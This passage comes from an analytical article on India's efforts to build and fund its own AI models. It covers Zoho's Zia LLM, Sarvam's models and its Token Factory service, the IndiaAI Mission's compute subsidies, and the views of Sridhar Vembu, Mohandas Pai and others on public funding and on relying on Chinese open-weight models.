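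People use the word "indigenous" for several of these. The Indian start-up Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M as a homegrown model, but built it by further training Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, in ten Indian languages. The venture capitalist Deedy Das called Sarvam-M's 23 downloads in two days "embarrassing". Vembu defended the company, saying that none of Zoho's products had ever been "an instant hit" and that instant success was "neither necessary nor sufficient" (Outlook Business, *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*). By November 2026 Sarvam was also offering Chinese models. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, Bordoloi (2026) asked whether India had missed its chance in AI, but was somewhat optimistic.

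A Chinese model on an Indian server is safer than an American one rented over the internet, even though no Indian helped to make it, because an Indian company could keep using it after a cut-off. Training a model from scratch has a more lasting benefit, since engineers who have done it once can do it again. Vembu's advice makes sense if companies use Chinese models while Indian engineers learn to train their own. If companies stop at the free models, India will still depend on foreign suppliers.

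### Zoho's attempt

Zoho has trained its own models. In July 2025 it announced Zia LLM, three models with 1.3, 2.6 and 7 billion parameters, for tasks such as summarising, writing code and extracting data from documents. *Zoho's $20-mn AI bet* (Agarwal, 2025) reported that the company had spent $20 million on AI over the previous year and used 256 Nvidia GPUs. Zoho wanted control of a part of its software that it would need to adjust constantly. Its chief evangelist, Raju Vegesna, said "We don't like black boxes" in Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM*.

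The training itself was cheap. Zoho says on its product page, *Zia LLM*, that the final 7-billion-parameter model took 50 days to train on 128 H100s. That is 153,600 GPU-hours, or about $307,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. This is less than 2% of the $20 million, so most of the money must have gone on other things, such as equipment, staff and experiments.

Zoho says the model outperforms Meta's Llama 2 7B and matches its Llama 3 8B. Meta reported using 1.3 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip to train Llama 3 8B. If Zoho's benchmarks are fair, it reached a similar level with about an eighth of the computing, which is a real achievement in frugal engineering. But Zoho ran the benchmarks itself, and Llama 3 was already 15 months old when Zia LLM appeared. Vegesna said Zoho also drew insights from the open models Llama and DeepSeek once development was under way.

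Zoho has been slower to deliver what it promised next. Zoho (2025) announced that customers would get Zia LLM and the first larger models before the end of the year, and that a reasoning model would follow. Bellamkonda (2025), in *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM*, said the next model would have 32 billion parameters. Agarwal's article gave a later deadline for the larger models, the end of 2026. Yet in early 2026 Ramamoorthy was still describing a family of smaller models for summarising and paraphrasing. The product page lists nothing larger than 7 billion parameters and marks that model "coming soon". The page is undated, so Zoho may have made more progress than it shows.

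Meanwhile, Zoho's customers have been getting Chinese models. In November 2025, Zoho Desk, its customer-support software, switched the default model for its generative features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Velantina V (2025), in *Qwen as the default open source Generative AI model for Zia*, told users that the change would improve reasoning and accuracy. So four months after announcing a model that it said matched Llama 3 8B, Zoho decided it needed a stronger one for its support software.

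Zoho's *Platform Details*, an undated help page for customers who build AI agents, offers a choice of four "in-house LLMs", meaning models that Zoho runs on its own machines. All four are Chinese, two versions of Qwen and two of GLM. The page also offers OpenAI's models but not Zia LLM. For the hardest jobs, Zoho does not rely on small models. The page's example of a team with a "complex autonomous agent" uses GLM 5, an earlier member of the same family as the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Zoho may still use Zia LLM inside its products, since Mani Vembu said customers would not have direct access to it.

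Zoho's business can succeed even if Zia LLM does not beat rival models. In September 2026 it launched Zia Chat, which lets employees search and work across all its applications from one place and lets each organisation choose which AI models to use. Vembu told reporters that the aim was to "commoditise intelligence" so that customers would not pay high prices for tokens, according to Business Standard's *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps* (2026). If models become cheap and interchangeable, Zoho can earn its money from the software around them. That plan is sensible for a software company, but it leaves the work of building models to others.

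Zoho's research is the part of Vembu's programme that would matter most, but it is also the hardest to judge. In June he did not describe the company's cheaper research methods, and he gave no results for the areas of investment he named, such as reinforcement learning and compilers. Outsiders cannot infer the methods from Zia LLM, because Zoho describes its architecture as similar to that of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Vembu spends about 70% of his time on code and says he files many patents, so some of the work may yet become public. Until Zoho publishes a method, or a model that depends on one, outsiders cannot tell whether its patient approach is producing results.

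## What should the government do, and where does Vembu stand in India's debate?

Zoho pays for its AI research out of its own profits. Few Indian companies can do that, and the best-known Indian models of 2026 were trained on GPUs that the government subsidises through the IndiaAI Mission. Vembu has spoken several times about what governments should pay for, but he does not seem to have commented publicly on the Mission by name, so it is unknown whether he approves of it.

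### The IndiaAI Mission

The Mission has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion) over five years, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). The budget covers computing, models, data, training, start-ups, applications and safety. Computing alone accounts for over 40% of it, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

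The government leaves most GPU purchases to private companies. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, told Choudhury and Tripathi in *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally* that companies invest in the hardware and the government assures them of customers by committing to procurement. Approved users then rent the chips at a reduced price. Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that by June 2026 the pool had passed 38,000 GPUs, against an original target of 10,000, and that an hour on one cost about ₹65 (around 70 US cents). That is roughly a third of the price DeepSeek assumed for V3.

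Sarvam was the first start-up to receive the Mission's support. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the government had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models by July 2026, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. Other recipients include Soket AI (which made EKA-1), the voice company Gnani.ai, the IT company Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen (a group of universities and research institutes).

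The first big results came at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, about a year after Vaishnaw said he hoped for an Indian model within ten months. Sarvam, whose core LLM team had about 15 people, unveiled models with 30 and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch on 4,096 H100s. BharatGen, which had received ₹989 crore, showed a model with 17 billion parameters for 22 Indian languages. Tech Mahindra presented a Hindi model for schools, starting with physics. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* called Sarvam's models the first homegrown foundation models, although Zoho had announced Zia LLM seven months earlier.

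Critics disagree about whether the government has spread its money too thinly or concentrated it too much. Bernstein analysts quoted in Outlook Business' *Explained* said that a fund shared among a handful of start-ups "barely registers globally". Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argued in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that the money was too concentrated. They cited an analysis by the news site ThePrint of computing subsidies up to 8 October 2026, which found that model builders had received 83% of the money and researchers, students and fellows 0.8%. Some researchers received only ₹18.

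Both complaints have some merit because the total is small. The model builders' 83% is ₹10.58 billion, or about $110 million, which would pay for about 20 final training runs like V3's. Concentrating the money on one developer would give it a realistic budget for experiments, but India's effort would then depend on the government choosing well.

The amount of computing the subsidies have bought is unclear. In August the government said it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Dividing ThePrint's subsidy total of ₹12.75 billion by those hours gives almost ₹1,370 an hour. That is about 20 times what users pay, so the official count probably leaves out most of the model builders' computing.

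The subsidised chips also have practical drawbacks. A consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes retraining models risky. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs were better suited to running models than to training frontier ones. He was more worried about data, and said 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

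Sahdev thinks the government should put data ahead of computing. He argues that companies worldwide are already competing to make computing cheaper and that any GPU bought today will soon be outdated, whereas India has an unusual advantage in its languages. His claim about prices looks weaker since the price of Zoho's servers quadrupled in 2026. But the argument for data does not depend on that claim, because foreign companies have less reason than India to collect recordings of a small Indian dialect.

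### Competitions, purchases and rankings

In April 2025, Vembu responded to a complaint by the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, that too many Indian start-ups worked on fast deliveries and too few on advanced technology. Vembu welcomed this as a challenge to engineers, but he did not want the state to pay for their inventions. In posts that IANS's *Roll up your sleeves* quoted, he wrote that the government is "not usually good at picking winners and losers". He suggested that it should hold competitions and buy the best Indian products.

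Under the Mission, the government chooses developers before they have built anything and helps pay for their computing, whereas Vembu proposes that it wait for a finished product. Taxpayers would then risk less on failures, but developers would have to raise the money to build the product. At $2 an hour each, renting 4,096 GPUs costs nearly $6 million a month. Nine months of rent at that price would have used up the $54 million Sarvam had raised from investors by the time of the summit.

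Vembu's answer to this problem was for start-ups to begin with products that are easier to sell, which he called "vitamins and painkillers", and live on that income while they looked for the cure for cancer. Zoho grew this way, using profits from ordinary business software to pay for research. This approach is slow, however, and Zoho had almost three decades to carry it out.

His examples in those posts were operating systems and robots, so they don't establish his view of a programme for AI models. His praise for Sarvam doesn't establish it either. At the February 2026 summit, he named the company as an example of the smaller, more efficient models he expected to become the norm in India, according to Asianet Newsable. The government had picked Sarvam in advance and subsidised its work. Vembu may have changed his mind about such subsidies, or he may simply have admired the engineering.

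In June 2026, Vembu estimated that entering the frontier AI race would cost over $100 billion and said he did not want the government to pay for it. He also made a much cheaper proposal, that the government assess India's capabilities in 100 critical technologies each year and publish the results as leaderboards. Kanchwala reported that this was part of a broader national effort on every layer of technology, from components to frontier models. It is unclear who would pay for the rest of that effort.

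The rankings could support Vembu's earlier procurement idea by giving officials a list of good Indian products to buy. Without those purchases, the rankings would be less effective. Where India has no producer at all, as with the insulating film that Ajinomoto makes, a ranking would show the gap but give no company a reason to spend years filling it. The government would also need competent judges in 100 fields, and companies would learn to prepare for the tests, as AI developers do for public benchmarks.

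### Applications, small models or large ones

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, made the best-known Indian argument against building a foundation model. Before DeepSeek's success, he argued that India should work on applications and leave the expensive models to others, according to Pravasi Samwad's *DeepSeek's success proves India can build frontier AI models* (2025). His argument is serious because most people will benefit from AI through a service that answers them in their own language. Many Indians still use basic phones, so Nilekani considers voice the only practical interface for them. Foreign companies are unlikely to build all of these services for India.

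DeepSeek weakened one part of his case by making a strong model look affordable, but strengthened another by giving the model away. As free models improve, an Indian application developer gains less from having a domestic one, provided foreign labs keep publishing their weights.

Kumar Vembu, Sridhar's brother, would start even earlier, with schools and universities. "We have mastered the art of wasting human talent," he told The Federal. He said that graduates can recite programming concepts but struggle to explain anything they have built, so employers have to train them. Large Indian companies also refuse to be a start-up's first customer. He wants successful companies to treat buying from start-ups almost as a social responsibility.

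The brothers agree more here than they do on foundation models. Both think Indian inventors need buyers more than grants, and Zoho's school for programmers is a small version of the education Kumar wants. But Sridhar considers dependence on foreign technology an urgent danger, while Kumar thinks better education will let India catch up in time.

The government once took the case for applications seriously enough to delay its support for models. Choudhury and Tripathi quoted Krishnan as saying that the model-building part of the Mission launched later because officials first debated whether India should rely on open-source models. A consensus then formed that India should use open-source models but also have its own, to represent its languages and culture and to avoid depending on a single country.

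The Economic Survey 2025–26, the finance ministry's annual review, recommended small models for specific jobs such as screening patients, advising farmers and assessing pupils. Such models can run on equipment India already has, and building them avoids a contest that a few rich companies dominate. This is close to Sridhar Vembu's position. However, 12 of the 20 proposals the Mission chose are for large models.

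A "small" model can mean several things. *Small Models May Be Right, But…* (Vision IAS, 2026) summarises a commentary that lists foreign open-weight models adapted by Indian engineers, models trained from scratch on Indian data, compressed copies of larger models, and older kinds of machine learning that do not use language models. A government that wants adapted models should pay for data and testing, but if it wants models trained from scratch, it must also pay for far more computing. The commentary concludes that officials would struggle to carry out the strategy without a clear definition of "small".

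Vembu's praise for Sarvam has the same problem. The company's larger model is small only compared with the very largest models, such as Kimi K3. It has 105 billion parameters, more than twice the 40 billion limit in IIT Madras's definition of a small model.

Vivek Raghavan, who co-founded Sarvam with Pratyush Kumar, does not think small models will be enough. In November 2026 he said the company would soon launch a model with a trillion parameters, for work such as programming, cybersecurity and research on biological molecules. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) also reported why he wants Indian models. A century ago India exported cotton and imported cloth, he said, and now it is "exporting data and importing intelligence". Foreign companies use Indians' questions to improve their models, and Indians pay for the improved versions.

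The comparison with cotton is imperfect, because India keeps its data when a foreign company copies it. But Indian developers miss out on feedback. A company learns from every question what its users want and where its model fails, which gives a popular model an advantage that a latecomer cannot buy. This argument is weaker when a foreign company promises not to train on its customers' questions.

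Zoho's own example of a complex agent runs on GLM 5, which supports Raghavan's case for larger models. Vembu also expects India to build larger models as costs fall, so his disagreement with Raghavan is partly about timing. If he is right about costs, waiting will save a great deal of money, but the leading models will have improved in the meantime and Indian engineers will have had less practice with large training runs. Jaspreet Bindra, the founder of the firm AI & Beyond, admired what Indian teams had done with few resources but told Business Today that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality".

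### Who should pay?

T. V. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, wants the government to spend far more. After the American order in June, he called for a public AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, about $5 billion, along with $21 billion in credit guarantees for cloud infrastructure, hardware and semiconductors. The fund would be about 24 times the Mission's average annual budget of about ₹2,074 crore. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* said it would quadruple annual spending, but the article compared one year of Pai's fund with the Mission's whole five-year budget.

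Pai also considers frontier LLMs a bubble. He told ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026) that there was no business to justify the $4 trillion the world had committed to AI, and that such models were out of India's reach for now. This is consistent with the spending he wants, because much of the money would go to the layers beneath the models. He counts five layers, which are power, chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications, and thinks India has meaningful capacity only in power and applications. By his figures, America has 40 gigawatts of cloud capacity and India has two. Indian data centres would be useful whichever company's model proved best, and Pai wants them to keep Indian data under Indian law.

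Vembu agrees with Pai about the bubble and the missing layers but not about the public money. If they are right about the bubble, Pai's plan would have India borrow to buy equipment at inflated prices, and much of it would need replacing in about five years. India might do better to buy after a crash, but if it waits, it will have little computing of its own if a foreign government cuts off access in the meantime. Pai's complaint that the present scheme is slow to pay out would matter under either plan. He would send the money through institutions such as the State Bank of India and bring in private investors.

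The author Rajiv Malhotra, who quarrelled publicly with Pai over the June order, blames India's IT companies. He told ThePrint that they had plenty of money but treated outsourcing profits as an end in themselves and did not invest in Indian chips, operating systems or search engines. Pai replied that outsourcing is a different business, and that expecting it to produce LLMs is like asking a commercial bank to become a venture capital fund. Zoho did reinvest its profits in technology, but it sold products from the beginning, so its success does not show that an outsourcing company could have done the same.

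The small home market is a further difficulty for Vembu's approach. Hemant Mohapatra, whose firm Lightspeed has invested in Sarvam, estimated in Business Today that Indian companies spend at most a few hundred million dollars on AI. Zoho has customers in North America, but a start-up specialising in Indian languages has few buyers abroad. This makes Vembu's proposal for public procurement more important, because the government could be such a company's first large customer.

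The government may also become a shareholder. It was set to acquire 1 to 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Taxpayers would share in any success, but the government would have a financial interest in one of the companies competing for its support.

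### Sarvam sells Chinese models

On 17 November 2026, the day of Raghavan's speech about a digital colony, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies and charges by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) reports that the catalogue includes Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma and several Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek V4. All of them run on GPUs in India. Many people online accused Sarvam of abandoning the independence it was supposed to represent.

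The founders replied that selling tokens would help pay for building models. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reported that Sarvam was already processing over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Raghavan said private investors had paid for all the chips involved. Kumar said the Mission's subsidy had gone towards training the 105-billion-parameter model, and that the government had paid it to the cloud companies that supplied the GPUs, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

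This answers the charge that Sarvam used public chips to sell Chinese models, but not whether the service makes India more self-reliant. That depends on which risk one is worried about. Customers who fear a sudden cut-off are better off, since the weights are already on Sarvam's machines. The service also partly meets Raghavan's concern about data, because customers' questions stay in India. An Indian company runs the service, which addresses Malhotra's objection that a data centre's location means little if foreigners control access to the data.

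Keeping data in India does not make it secure. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now charge about $1,000 a terabyte for prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models. Some contain passwords or details of banks' internal systems. India has no mature standard for checking whether an AI service is safe, and the two writers ask why hundreds of Indian start-ups are not trying to provide one.

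Vembu does not appear to have commented on Token Factory, or on whether Sarvam, which the government chose to build Indian models, should also sell Chinese ones. Sarvam's customers are doing what he advised in June, when he recommended Chinese open-weight models. Zoho also hosts Qwen and GLM for its customers, but it is spending its own money.

The founders' defence resembles his advice about vitamins and painkillers, with tokens as the painkiller and Indian models as the cure. The risk is that selling tokens, the easier business, displaces building models. Krutrim, an Indian AI company founded by Bhavish Aggarwal, set out to build foundation models and has since turned to cloud services. Sarvam still says it will build its trillion-parameter model, and the comparison will be more convincing if it spends its income from DeepSeek's tokens on that.
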